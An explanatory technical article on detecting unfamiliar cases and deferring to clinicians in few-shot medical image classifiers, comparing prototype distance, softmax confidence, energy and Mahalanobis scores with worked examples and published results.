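# Out-of-distribution detection and clinician deferral in few-shot medical image classifiers

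## What is a few-shot medical image classifier, and what is an unfamiliar case?

A few-shot medical image classifier is a program that assigns a medical image to one of several diseases after learning each disease from a few labelled examples, typically one to twenty. It always chooses from this fixed list of diseases, even when the image shows something else. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of identifying such images. Cases that resemble the training material are called in-distribution (ID), and the others are called OOD, or unfamiliar.

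To detect unfamiliar cases, the program computes a score for each image, and the clinic sends images with suspicious scores to a clinician, a step called deferral. Two simple scores are prototype distance and softmax confidence. Prototype distance is the distance from an image to the nearest of the classifier's stored class averages, and a large value suggests an unfamiliar case. Softmax confidence is the largest probability that the classifier gives to any disease on its list, and a low value suggests an uncertain case. The two scores can rank the same images differently, and which is better for a clinic depends partly on whether it wants to catch wrong diagnoses or images unlike the training images.

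### Why some diseases have so few labelled images

Labelling medical images takes specialists' time. *How Well Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer to Medical Imaging?* (Anton, Castelli and colleagues, 2022) lists this, along with expense and patient privacy, among the reasons why large annotated collections are hard to build in medicine.

Money does not help much when the disease is rare. *MetaChest*, by Montalvo-Lezama and Fuentes-Pineda, pools four public collections of chest X-rays into a set of 479,215 images. Effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lung, appears in 128,189 of them, about a hundred times as many as hernia, which appears in 1,231. Both are among the fifteen most common findings in those collections. Counts are much lower for rare skin diseases. *Zero-Training Task-Specific Model Synthesis for Few-Shot Medical Image Classification* (2025) includes a test set of ten such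 diseases with 10 to 20 images each.

A dermatology clinic might have five labelled images of each of five conditions: melanoma, common mole, basal cell carcinoma, seborrhoeic keratosis (a harmless wart-like growth) and dermatofibroma (a harmless firm nodule). Each labelled image of a class is a "shot", so a classifier that learns the conditions from these images is a 5-shot classifier, or in full a 5-way 5-shot classifier (five classes with five shots each). The 25 images together form its support set. An ordinary image network has millions of adjustable parameters. If trained from scratch on 25 images, it would learn their incidental details, such as a hair or a ruler at the edge of the frame, and perform badly on new patients.

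### How a prototypical network classifies

Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, dealt with this problem by leaving almost nothing to learn from the support set. Their method begins with a network that turns any image into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that similar images lie close together. The program embeds the support images and averages them class by class. The average is the class's prototype:

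$$\mathbf{c}_k = \frac{1}{|S_k|}\sum_{x_i \in S_k} f(x_i)$$

Here *f* is the network, *S<sub>k</sub>* is the set of support images of class *k*, and |*S<sub>k</sub>*| is the number of images in that set, which is five for the clinic. A new image gets the label of the nearest prototype.

Real embeddings have dozens to thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the five melanoma images have the embeddings (1, 2), (2, 1), (2, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 2). Their average, the melanoma prototype, is (2, 2). Suppose the prototype for common moles is (6, 3). A new lesion at (3, 3) has a squared distance of 1 + 1 = 2 to the melanoma prototype and 9 + 0 = 9 to the mole prototype, so if the other three prototypes are farther away than melanoma's, the program classifies the lesion as melanoma.

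The embedding network is trained on other classes that have plenty of images. Snell and colleagues trained theirs on thousands of mock few-shot tasks called episodes. Each episode draws some classes at random, takes a few images of each as a support set and holds back other images of the same classes as queries. The program computes the prototypes and converts each query's distances to them into class probabilities with a softmax function, which gives every class a share proportional to *e* raised to minus its distance. Training then adjusts the network to raise the probability of the query's true class. The trained network can then be used for classes that were not in its training data.

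On *mini*ImageNet, a benchmark of small everyday photographs, the method distinguished five new classes with 49.4% accuracy when given one image per class and 68.2% when given five. Guessing would give 20%. Accuracy was clearly higher with squared Euclidean distance, the square of the straight-line distance between two embeddings, than with cosine distance, which compares only their directions.

Prototypical classifiers appeal to hospitals because a new task requires new prototypes but no retraining. Kuritcyn, Kletzander and colleagues (2024), in *Towards interactive AI-authoring with prototypical few-shot classifiers in histopathology*, trained a network on colon tissue, then applied it to cancers of the urinary tract using three annotated regions per tissue subclass. It sorted image patches into tumour, healthy and dead tissue with 93.6% accuracy. Each region supplies many patches, so three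 regions provide more labelled examples than three shots would. They also kept several prototypes per class, unlike the original method, because tumours vary too much in appearance for a single average to represent them well. Skin diseases may well pose the same difficulty.

Few-shot classifiers can work without episodic training. Rashid, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Learning Pipeline for Monkeypox Skin Disease Classification Using CNN Feature Extractors*, used an existing image network without further training and assigned images of pox-like skin diseases to the nearest class average, computed from one, five or ten images per class. *Foundation Models as Class-Incremental Learners for Dermatological Image Classification* (2025) applies the same method to skin lesions, using embeddings from large pretrained networks (foundation models) that are also left unchanged. In *MetaChest*,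 an ordinary pretrained network with conventional training consistently outperformed an extension of the prototypical network on chest X-rays. Those X-rays may show several diseases at once, so the result does not transfer directly to a classifier that picks one disease per lesion, but it does show that the specialised method is not always more accurate.

### Starting from a vision-language model

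The current alternative starts from a vision-language model, a pair of networks trained together on images and their captions. One network embeds images and the other embeds text, and training brings each image and its own caption close together in a shared space. Such a model can classify without any labelled images (zero-shot). The user writes a description of each disease, and the model embeds the descriptions and assigns each new image to the disease whose description is closest. A few labelled images then help correct errors caused by the descriptions.

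*Few-Shot, Now for Real* (Silva-Rodríguez, Shakeri and colleagues, 2025) does this by combining each disease's text embedding with the embeddings of its support images to form a prototype. The text has less influence as the number of images grows, and a disease with no images is represented by its description alone. *Prompt-Anchored Residual Adaptation for Biomedical Vision-Language Models* (Kang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) forms similar prototypes by adding the text embedding to those of the support images, so with five images the text contributes one part in six. Class averages are thus still used in models other than the networks they were invented for, and prototype distance is available in both designs. Both also provide softmax confidence, which papers on vision-language models call maximum concept matching (MCM).

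Across nine tasks using tissue slides, eye photographs and chest X-rays, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 50.1% with descriptions alone and 63.0% with four images per class. When they drew the same total number of images in proportion to how common each disease is, which left some diseases with none, their method still reached 60.2%. An older method, Tip-Adapter, fell from 60.8% to 37.7%, below the 50.1% achieved without images.

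The choice of images in the support set also matters. Kang and colleagues repeated their experiments with 20 different support sets per task. On a COVID-19 task, the accuracy of one widely used method, CoOp, ranged from 33.9% with the worst set to 74.4% with the best. All of these figures measure accuracy on known diseases, not OOD detection. But changing the support images also moves the prototype and changes distances to it, so a detection result from a single support set should be treated with the same caution.

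### Three kinds of unfamiliar case

Suppose all 25 of the clinic's images came from one dermatoscope, a hand-held magnifier with its own light. A new image can then be unfamiliar in three different ways.

A patient may have a sixth disease that is not on the classifier's list, such as Merkel cell carcinoma, a rare and aggressive skin cancer. Every answer the classifier can give is then wrong. This is a new-class shift, which many papers call semantic shift or open set.

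**A known disease from another device** is an example of domain shift, or covariate shift. A family doctor might, for instance, send a melanoma photographed with a phone. Melanoma is one of the classifier's classes, so it may well classify the image correctly. Kuritcyn and colleagues digitised the same tissue sections with several scanners, and the colours came out visibly different. Their classifier still kept an accuracy of around 90% across scanners and hospitals, about the same as on images from its original source, because they had artificially varied the colours during training. When Rashid and colleagues tested their mpox classifier on images from other datasets, its performance held up fairly well at separating mpox from everything else but became significantly worse at telling several skin diseases apart.

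Someone might upload **an image that is not of skin**, such as a holiday photograph or a chest X-ray. This is far OOD, and no diagnosis from the list would be meaningful.

In their survey *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis*, Hong, Yue and colleagues (2024) make much the same division, based on what causes the shift. An image from the wrong kind of machine or the wrong part of the body has a contextual shift, and an image of a new disease has a semantic shift. Differences in viewing angle, image quality, laboratory procedure or patient group are covariate shifts, so a child's chest X-ray counts as OOD for a classifier trained on adults. They would reject wrong-context images outright, but they think a good model should handle images with slight covariate shifts rather than reject them.

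Because of that disagreement over what to reject, a single figure for OOD detection means little unless the reader knows which images the researchers used as OOD cases. A score that flags every holiday photograph may still miss the Merkel cell carcinoma, and Hong and colleagues report that existing methods do worst on new diseases. *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025) covers both new classes and domain shift, a combination known as full-spectrum OOD detection.

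### Unfamiliar, ambiguous and wrong

A lesion can be hard to diagnose even when it is familiar to the classifier. For example, a mole with an irregular border, photographed with the clinic's own dermatoscope, can lie halfway between the prototypes for mole and melanoma. The image is ambiguous rather than unfamiliar, because the classifier has examples of both conditions and the image fits either. Hong and colleagues describe this difference in terms of two sources of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data themselves, for instance from diseases that overlap in appearance, and more training images will not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, and more images of the right sort will reduce it. Five pictures of Merkel cell carcinoma would give the classifier a sixth prototype, but five more pictures of ordinary moles might not help it classify the borderline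 one.

An ambiguous lesion can lie close to two prototypes and have its probability split between them. An unfamiliar lesion can lie far from all five and still get a high probability for one disease, because softmax compares the diseases only with each other. This is the main reason the two scores can disagree.

Failure detection is the task of separating wrong predictions from right ones, whether or not the image is OOD. It overlaps with OOD detection, but the two tasks can differ on which cases should be flagged. The phone picture of a melanoma is OOD, but if the classifier labels it "melanoma", the prediction is not a failure. The borderline mole is ID, but the classifier may still label it wrongly. The two tasks always agree on new diseases and images that are not of skin, because these cases are OOD and certain to get a wrong label.

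The table gives five images with invented prototype distances.

| Image | Prototype distance | OOD? | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical mole, dermatoscope | 1 | No | Right |
| Borderline mole, dermatoscope | 2 | No | Wrong |
| Typical keratosis, dermatoscope | 3 | No | Right |
| Merkel cell carcinoma, dermatoscope | 5 | Yes | Wrong |
| Melanoma, phone | 6 | Yes | Right |

The distance detects OOD images perfectly here, since both score higher than all three ID images. But it is no better than chance at detecting wrong diagnoses, because the wrong diagnosis has the larger distance in only three of the six possible pairs of a wrong and a right diagnosis.

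### The measures

Counting pairs in this way gives **AUROC** (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the most common measure in the field. For OOD detection, it is the chance that the score ranks a random OOD case as more unfamiliar than a random ID case. A value of 100% is perfect, and 50% is no better than guessing. The same five numbers in the table give an AUROC of 100% for OOD detection and 50% for failure detection. Papers report AUROC for both tasks, so a value means little unless the task is stated.

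AUROC describes a ranking, but a clinic needs a cut-off. **FPR95** is the share of OOD cases that the classifier wrongly accepts when the threshold is set to accept 95% of ID cases, so lower is better. Suppose a test has 100 ID images and 20 OOD images. If the threshold that accepts 95 of the ID images also accepts 8 of the OOD images, FPR95 is 8/20, or 40%. FPR stands for "false positive rate", where a positive is an accepted image. Hong and colleagues instead label OOD cases as the positives. Read literally, FPR95 would then mean the share of ID cases flagged when the threshold catches 95% of OOD cases, which can be a very different number.

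**Coverage** is the share of cases that the classifier decides without deferring to a clinician. If it sends 40 of 200 patients to the dermatologist, coverage is 80%.

The **risk-coverage curve** shows the error rate among the decided cases (the risk) at every level of coverage. Coverage starts at 100% and falls as cases are deferred, most suspicious first. Imagine ten patients ranked from least to most suspicious, with wrong diagnoses at places 4, 9 and 10. With all ten decided, the risk is 3 in 10, or 30%. Deferring the last two removes two errors, so the risk falls to 1 in 8, or 12.5%, at 80% coverage. Deferring three more raises the risk to 20% at 50% coverage, because the error at place 4 remains among only five decided cases. A good score gives a curve that falls early and stays low. Hong and colleagues describe a mammography study that similarly measured the classifier's performance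 on only a set share of the most certain cases. Performance should improve as that share shrinks.

The risk-coverage curve reflects what happens to patients more closely than the other measures, because it counts wrong diagnoses and gives no credit for flagging an unusual image that the classifier would have read correctly. However, it depends on the mix of cases in the test, so a test with no rare diseases cannot show whether the score would have flagged one.

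### What deferral means in a clinic

Deferring a case means withholding the automatic diagnosis and sending the case to a clinician. The next step depends on the case. A holiday photograph needs a new upload and no medical judgement. A poor phone picture may need a second image taken with the dermatoscope. The Merkel cell carcinoma needs a specialist and probably a biopsy, and Hong and colleagues note that once a physician has labelled such a case, it can help to update the model. This update takes little computation with a prototypical classifier, because adding a class requires only a new average.

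Deferral can go wrong in two ways. The first is a missed unfamiliar case, in which the classifier labels an image it should have passed to a clinician. If the disease is not on the classifier's list, the patient gets a wrong diagnosis, and nothing in the output suggests the error. If a Merkel cell carcinoma is labeled "dermatofibroma", for example, a fast-growing cancer goes untreated until somebody looks again. Missing a domain shift matters less if the diagnosis happens to be right.

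The opposite error is a needless review, where a clinician spends time on a case that the classifier had right. One such review takes a few minutes and may worry a patient who has to wait, but a detector can cause many of them. If the detector from the FPR95 example screens 1,000 patients, 20 of whom have unfamiliar conditions, it catches 12 of the 20 and misses 8. It also flags 5% of the 980 familiar cases, which is 49 people. The dermatologist receives 61 referrals, and four in five of them are familiar cases. Some of the 49 reviews are still useful, because those patients have ambiguous lesions that the classifier got wrong. But if a clinic bought the program because it was short of dermatologists, every needless review uses up some of the time the program was meant to save. A dermatologist who finds nothing unusual in most referrals may also start to read them less carefully.

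## How are prototype distance and softmax confidence computed, and when do they disagree?

A prototypical classifier computes both scores from the distances between a new image and the prototypes. Prototype distance is the smallest of these distances, whereas softmax confidence depends only on the differences between them, so the two scores can disagree about an image far from every prototype.

### From distances to probabilities

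Before it gives probabilities, a classifier gives each class a raw number called a logit, which may be positive or negative. Softmax confidence is the largest of the probabilities that the softmax function computes from the logits:

$$\text{confidence}(x)=\max_k \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

*z<sub>k</sub>* is the logit of class *k*, and the sum runs over all classes. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed this score, under the name maximum softmax probability, for both failure detection and OOD detection. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection".

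They did not claim that the softmax probability is accurate. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%. Confidence still separated noise from digits with an AUROC of 90%, because most real digits scored higher. A detector only has to rank images correctly, so it can use inflated probabilities as long as familiar images still tend to score higher than unfamiliar ones.

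In a prototypical network, the logit of a class is minus the squared Euclidean distance to its prototype:

$$z_k=-D_k,\qquad D_k=\lVert f(x)-\mathbf{c}_k\rVert^2$$

Prototype distance is the smallest *D<sub>k</sub>*. Some programs use cosine distance instead, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the embedding and the prototype:

$$D_k^{\cos}=1-\frac{f(x)\cdot\mathbf{c}_k}{\lVert f(x)\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{c}_k\rVert}$$

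Cosine distance ignores the length of an embedding, so a query at (20, 20) has a cosine distance of 0 from a melanoma prototype at (2, 2), even though the squared Euclidean distance is 648. Whether the length is useful information or noise depends on the network. *A Closer Look at Prototype Classifier for Few-shot Image Classification* (2021) derives a theoretical bound for prototype classifiers that depends on how much the lengths vary. If all embeddings and prototypes are first rescaled to length 1, both distances give the same ranking, because the squared Euclidean distance is then exactly twice the cosine distance. Rescaling also limits the squared Euclidean distance to at most 4 for any image.

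### An example with two prototypes

Suppose a classifier has prototypes for only two diseases, at (0, 0) and (2, 0). The table gives both scores for four queries, using squared Euclidean distance.

| Query | Squared distances to the two prototypes | Prototype distance | Softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 and 4 | 0 | 0.982 |
| (0, 10) | 100 and 104 | 100 | 0.982 |
| (−10, 0) | 100 and 144 | 100 | almost 1 |
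| (1, 0) | 1 and 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The first query lies exactly on a prototype and the second is far from both, yet they get the same confidence. Moving from (0, 0) to (0, 10) adds 100 to both distances, and adding any constant *a* to every distance leaves the softmax unchanged:

$$\frac{e^{-(D_k+a)}}{\sum_j e^{-(D_j+a)}}=\frac{e^{-a}\,e^{-D_k}}{e^{-a}\sum_j e^{-D_j}}=\frac{e^{-D_k}}{\sum_j e^{-D_j}}$$

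Snell and colleagues derive a general version of this. They expand the squared distance into three terms, one of which is the squared length of the query's embedding. This term is the same for every class, so it cancels, leaving a linear function of the embedding. In the example, the second squared distance exceeds the first by 4 − 4*x*, where *x* is the query's horizontal position. The vertical position has no effect. At *x* = −10 the difference is 44, which is why the third query gets almost complete confidence.

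The query at (1, 0) is close to both prototypes and gets the lowest confidence possible with two classes. A clinic that deferred on low confidence would review this case and accept the classifier's predictions for the two remote ones. If it deferred on large distance, it would do the reverse. The results differ because softmax confidence measures how ambiguous a case is between the known diseases, while prototype distance measures how far the case is from all of them.

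An image can also be both remote and ambiguous. A query at (1, 10) has a prototype distance of 101 and a confidence of 0.5, so either score would flag it. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that OOD images tend to get lower confidence than familiar ones, so many real OOD images may be both remote and ambiguous. However, the softmax formula does not guarantee that a remote image will get low confidence.

The problem comes from using differences between distances, whereas *Distance-Ratio-Based Formulation for Metric Learning* (2022) uses their ratios. In a simple version, each class's confidence would be proportional to the inverse of its squared distance. The query at (0, 10) would then get a confidence of 104/204, or 0.51, because the ratio of its squared distances, 100 and 104, is close to 1.

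There is a good argument for using softmax confidence to detect wrong diagnoses on familiar images, because training fits the softmax probabilities to the true chance of each label given the image. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, therefore expect softmax confidence to best reflect whether a diagnosis is right, and expect scores that depart from these probabilities to do this less well. They also point out that a system that rejects cases may not need to distinguish ambiguous images from unfamiliar ones, since it should reject wrong predictions on both. That holds for the decision to defer, but the clinic may still want to know why a case was deferred, since ambiguous and unfamiliar images need different follow-up.

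### Confidence far from the training data

Ordinary networks can also give high confidence to distant inputs, like the query at (−10, 0). Many of them use ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative numbers with zero. Such a network is piecewise linear, meaning that its input space divides into regions and each logit is a linear function of the input within each region. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) shows that these networks almost always give high confidence far from their training data.

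A straight line leading away from the training images eventually stays within one region, where each logit changes at a constant rate. If two logits are 3*t* and *t* at distance *t*, the gap between them is 2*t*, so the confidence is 0.88 at *t* = 1 and above 0.99999 at *t* = 10. The confidence approaches 1 along any such line unless the two fastest-rising logits rise at exactly the same rate.

Pixel values are bounded, so no image lies infinitely far from the training data, and the theorem does not predict how confident a network will be about a given image. For bounded inputs like these, Hein and colleagues propose a training method that enforces low confidence away from the data.

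An unfamiliar object in an image can also make a classifier overconfident. Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024), in *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, trained skin-lesion classifiers on images without rulers and found that a ruler in a new image could raise the softmax confidence. One of their explanations is that the unfamiliar object may resemble a pattern the network has learned to associate with a diagnosis.

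Prototype distance can also miss such errors, because it depends on the network's representation of the image. If the network has not learned to represent the features that distinguish Merkel cell carcinoma from dermatofibroma, it may place a carcinoma close to the dermatofibroma prototype. The distance will then be small and the softmax confidence high, so neither score will flag the case.

### Maximum logit and energy

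Two other scores use the logits without turning them into probabilities. The maximum logit is the largest *z<sub>k</sub>*. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (2019) recommends it for classifiers with many classes, because the number of classes does not affect this score. In a prototypical network, the largest logit is the negative of the smallest distance, so maximum logit and prototype distance rank images identically.

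In a vision-language model, the logits are cosine similarities between the image and the disease descriptions, so the maximum logit corresponds to the cosine distance to the nearest description. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues that the softmax score (MCM) generally separates in-distribution from out-of-distribution images better than the maximum logit in these models, because it also takes the other classes into account.

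Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed the energy score:

$$E(x)=-T\log\sum_j e^{z_j/T}$$

A high energy suggests an unfamiliar image. The temperature *T* is a constant, set to 1 here. In a prototypical network, adding *a* to every distance also adds *a* to the energy, so the energy still reflects absolute distance. The four queries in the table have energies of about −0.02, 99.98, 100 and 0.31. The two remote queries have much higher energies than the others, but the ambiguous one looks nearly as familiar as the first.

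Liu and colleagues also show how the scores are related:

$$\log(\text{confidence})=E(x)+\max_k z_k$$

For the query at (0, 10), adding the energy and the maximum logit gives 99.98 − 100 = −0.02, the logarithm of the softmax confidence, 0.982. Both terms include how far the image is from all the prototypes, but with opposite signs, so this distance cancels in the sum. In one published example, a small photograph from the training domain and a house number from outside it got softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.99. Their negative energies differed much more, at 11.19 and 7.11.

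Snell and colleagues note that squared Euclidean distance corresponds to a model in which each class forms a round Gaussian cloud around its prototype. Under that model, the softmax gives the probability of each disease, assuming the image shows one of the listed diseases. Energy is the negative log of the density of embeddings at the image's embedding, up to a constant, so it is high where familiar cases are rare.

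Energy reflects absolute distance only if the logits include it. The squared length of the query does not affect the diagnosis, so a programmer may drop it and use the remaining linear function as the logits. The queries at (0, 0) and (0, 10) then get the same energy. In an ordinary ReLU network, the logits are not distances. With the logits 3*t* and *t* from above, the energy falls towards minus infinity as *t* grows, so images farther away are scored as more familiar.

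### Temperature

The temperature also appears in the softmax, where the program divides every logit by *T* before computing the probabilities:

$$\text{confidence}_T(x)=\max_k\frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more equal. For the query at (0, 0), raising *T* from 1 to 4 lowers the confidence from 0.982 to 0.731. Developers usually adjust *T* to calibrate a classifier, so that predictions made with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) describes temperature scaling as the simplest correction for miscalibrated networks and often the most effective. Developers normally choose *T* using labelled images kept out of training, but a clinic with five images per disease can set aside only a few.

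Changing the temperature does not change the diagnosis, because the largest logit stays the largest. It also cannot separate the first two queries in the table, which both have a confidence of 0.731 at *T* = 4. With only two classes, temperature cannot change how cases rank by confidence.

With three or more classes, changing the softmax temperature *T* can change which of two cases has the higher confidence. Suppose case A has squared distances of 0, 1 and 10 to three prototypes, and case B has 0, 1.5 and 1.5. At *T* = 1, A has the higher confidence, 0.73 against 0.69. At *T* = 0.5, B does, 0.91 against 0.88. Confidence depends mostly on the second-nearest prototype when the temperature is low, and the farther prototypes gain influence as it rises. Two papers that test the same model at different temperatures may therefore report different AUROCs for softmax confidence.

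Models that use cosine similarity need a low temperature to give decisive probabilities, because their similarities all lie between −1 and 1. If the two best descriptions have similarities of 0.30 and 0.25 and the others contribute negligibly, the confidence is 0.51 at *T* = 1 and 0.99 at *T* = 0.01. Some papers multiply the similarities by a constant instead of dividing them by *T*. In *MARVEL*, a method for medical data with very unequal class sizes, Anudeep and Sundaresan (2026) describe classifiers that multiply each cosine similarity by a concentration parameter κ, which is equivalent to 1/*T*.

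### Distances that account for the spread of a class

Squared Euclidean distance treats all directions alike, although the embeddings of one disease usually vary more in some directions than in others. Suppose mole embeddings have a variance of 4 in the first direction and 0.25 in the second. A lesion 2 units from the mole prototype has a squared distance of 4 in either direction, but that distance is ordinary in the first and very unusual in the second. Dividing the squared distance by the variance gives 4/4 = 1 in the first direction and 4/0.25 = 16 in the second.

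Mahalanobis distance does this for all directions at once and allows for correlations between them:

$$\text{MD}_k(x)=(f(x)-\mathbf{c}_k)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f(x)-\mathbf{c}_k)$$

Σ is the covariance matrix, which contains the variance of each dimension and the covariance of each pair of dimensions. The OOD score is the smallest MD<sub>k</sub>. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee et al., 2018) introduced the score for neural networks. Lee et al. estimate a single matrix for all classes from the deviations of training images from their class averages. Anthony and Kamnitsas instead compute a separate matrix for each class, which requires more images.

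Mahalanobis distance can miss new classes that resemble the known ones. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) traced this to directions in feature space that don't help distinguish new classes from known ones. In a test with everyday photographs, images of new and known classes differed mainly in the 120 directions with the most variance, but the other directions still contributed a large part of the total distance.

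If the embeddings in each class follow a Gaussian distribution in 512 dimensions, the squared Mahalanobis distance of a familiar case averages 512, with a standard deviation of 32. A new disease that adds 20 to this total through a few informative directions will barely stand out from this variation.

Ren and colleagues therefore subtract a background distance:

$$\text{RMD}_k(x)=\text{MD}_k(x)-\text{MD}_0(x)$$

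The relative Mahalanobis distance for class k, RMD<sub>k</sub>, is the distance to that class's Gaussian, MD<sub>k</sub>, minus MD<sub>0</sub>, the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all training images regardless of class. Uninformative directions contribute about equally to both distances, so the subtraction largely cancels them. Using the smallest RMD<sub>k</sub> across classes as the score raised the AUROC for new classes in that test from 75% to 81%.

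Both methods assume Gaussian clouds. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, tested this assumption and found that the embeddings of each class were not normally distributed. Their alternative uses no class averages. It rescales every embedding to length 1 and measures the distance to the *m*-th nearest training image:

$$r_m(x)=\lVert \tilde f(x)-\tilde f(x_{(m)})\rVert$$

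The tilde marks a rescaled embedding, and *x*<sub>(m)</sub> is the *m*-th nearest training image. This measure is usually called k-nearest-neighbour distance, with *k* in place of *m*. Sun and colleagues used the 50th neighbour for a set of ten classes and the 200th for a set of a hundred, so the method as they ran it needs more than the clinic's 25 images. A smaller *m* would fit, but any value above 5 includes images of a second disease, since each disease has only five. At *m* = 1, a single odd support image can strongly affect the distance. If one of the 25 shows a ruler, other images with rulers may look familiar whatever disease they show.

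### What a small support set does to distance

Few images also affect plain prototype distance, because an average of five embeddings is only an estimate of the true class centre. Suppose that the embeddings of a disease vary independently around their centre, with variance *s*² in each of *d* dimensions. A new case of the disease deviates from the centre by *s*² per dimension on average, in squared terms. The average of *K* support images deviates from it by *s*²/*K*. The two errors are independent, so they add up:

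$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x)-\mathbf{c}_k\rVert^2=d\,s^2\left(1+\frac{1}{K}\right)$$

With *d* = 512 and *s*² = 1, the average squared distance of a genuine case is 1,024 for one image per class, 614 for five, 538 for twenty and 512 for an unlimited number. A threshold chosen with plentiful images can therefore reject most genuine cases in a few-shot classifier. If the embeddings are Gaussian, a threshold that accepts 95% of genuine cases with exact class centres is about 566. With five-shot prototypes, the same threshold would flag about nine in ten genuine cases as unfamiliar. Real dimensions are correlated and have unequal variances, so the actual figures will differ, but the threshold still has to be set for the number of images per class.

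The ranking is affected less. If the centre of an unlisted disease lies at a squared distance of 100 from the centre of the nearest listed one, and both have the same spread, cases of the unlisted disease have an average squared distance of 714 from the five-shot prototype, still 100 more than genuine cases. The random variation gets worse, because a prototype may happen to shift towards the unlisted disease or away from it.

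When every class has the same number of images, the extra *ds*²/*K* is the same for each class and cancels on average in the softmax. Otherwise, the diseases with the fewest images appear farther away than they should. Even when the term cancels, the probabilities are slightly too extreme. Under the round Gaussian model, the correct temperature is 2*s*² if the class centres are known exactly, but 2*s*²(1 + 1/*K*) if they are estimated from *K* images, which is 20% higher for five images.

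The variance *s*² depends on how the network was trained. *A Theoretical Analysis of the Number of Shots in Few-Shot Learning* (2019) compared the embeddings of prototypical networks trained with one to ten images per class in each episode. Networks trained with fewer images had less variation within classes relative to the variation between them. This partly compensates for poor prototypes, and it fits Snell and colleagues' finding that training usually works best with the same number of shots as the final task.

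### Why 25 images do not give a usable covariance matrix

Mahalanobis distance can't be computed from the clinic's 25 embeddings, because it divides by the variance in each direction and some of those variances are zero. The embeddings have 512 dimensions, but after subtracting the five class averages, they vary in at most 25 − 5 = 20 independent directions. The estimated variance is exactly zero in at least 492 directions, so the covariance matrix is singular and has no inverse.

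*Igeood* (2022) notes that the matrix often lacks full rank even with ordinary training sets, and that a pseudo-inverse then replaces the inverse. A pseudo-inverse divides by the variance where it is above zero and gives all other directions a weight of zero. This would be dangerous in the clinic, because a lesion could differ enormously from every mole in the 492 directions that the support set does not cover and still have a distance of zero. Relative Mahalanobis distance does not solve this, because its background matrix comes from the same 25 images. *Towards Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also reports that it becomes less effective in high dimensions, where correlations are difficult to estimate.

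One remedy is to estimate Σ from a larger dataset, such as thousands of public images of common skin diseases, and use the clinic's own 25 images only for the prototypes. Lee and colleagues do something similar when they add a class to an existing classifier. They compute the new class average and then update the shared matrix, giving each class equal weight. If the classifier already has 100 classes, a new disease with five images contributes about 1% of the matrix, so its poorly estimated covariance has little effect. This assumes that the new disease varies in roughly the same directions as the old ones. A rare tumour that looks different in every patient may not, and the score could then flag genuine cases of it as out-of-distribution.

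The other remedy, shrinkage, mixes the estimated matrix with a simple one that has the same variance in every direction:

$$\Sigma_\lambda=(1-\lambda)\,\Sigma+\lambda\,v\,I$$

Here *v* is the average variance, *I* is the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere), and λ lies between 0 and 1. Any λ above zero gives every direction some variance, so the inverse exists. With 25 images, λ has to be fairly large because the 20 directions with measured variance are poorly estimated. At λ = 1, the estimated shape is lost entirely, and the score ranks cases exactly as squared Euclidean distance does.

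## Which score works better when training images are plentiful?

With about a hundred or more training images per class, distance-based scores usually detect OOD images better than softmax confidence does, but softmax confidence is usually better at detecting wrong diagnoses. The advantage of distance-based scores can be large for OOD images that come from another scanner or have a foreign object in the frame, but it often disappears when a new disease is the only difference. Most of the evidence concerns Mahalanobis distance, which needs a covariance matrix, rather than the plain prototype distance that a 5-shot classifier can compute.

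### Rulers and annotations

Anthony and Kamnitsas measured OOD detection and failure detection on the same images. They sorted two public datasets by whether an image contains an artefact, an object that carries no information about the disease. The artefacts were rulers in the skin images and annotations in the breast-ultrasound images. They trained classifiers on 90% of the images without artefacts and kept the other 10% as familiar test cases. The 478 images with artefacts, 250 of skin and 228 of breast tissue, served as OOD cases. The artefacts create a domain shift, so the classifier can still be right about an OOD image.

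Anthony and Kamnitsas trained the skin classifier on about 1,260 images to separate moles from other lesions, and the ultrasound classifier on about 500 images to distinguish normal, benign and malignant cases. They trained two network designs, ResNet18 and VGG16, five times each. The table gives the average AUROCs in per cent.

| Images and network | OOD detection: softmax | OOD detection: Mahalanobis | Failure detection: softmax | Failure detection: Mahalanobis |
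|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin, ResNet18 | 49.3 | 76.9 | 64.0 | 62.1 |
| Skin, VGG16 | 51.9 | 72.5 | 62.0 | 57.8 |
| Ultrasound, ResNet18 | 55.8 | 77.1 | 66.3 | 52.7 |
| Ultrasound, VGG16 | 52.4 | 72.5 | 62.4 | 52.2 |

Softmax confidence was close to guessing at detecting rulers, and Mahalanobis distance beat it by 20 to 28 points in every row. Neither score was good at failure detection, which means finding wrong diagnoses, but softmax confidence did better. It led by 10 to 14 points on ultrasound, where Mahalanobis distance was barely better than guessing. On skin images with ResNet18 it led by only 1.9 points, which could easily be chance because the familiar test set had only about 140 images.

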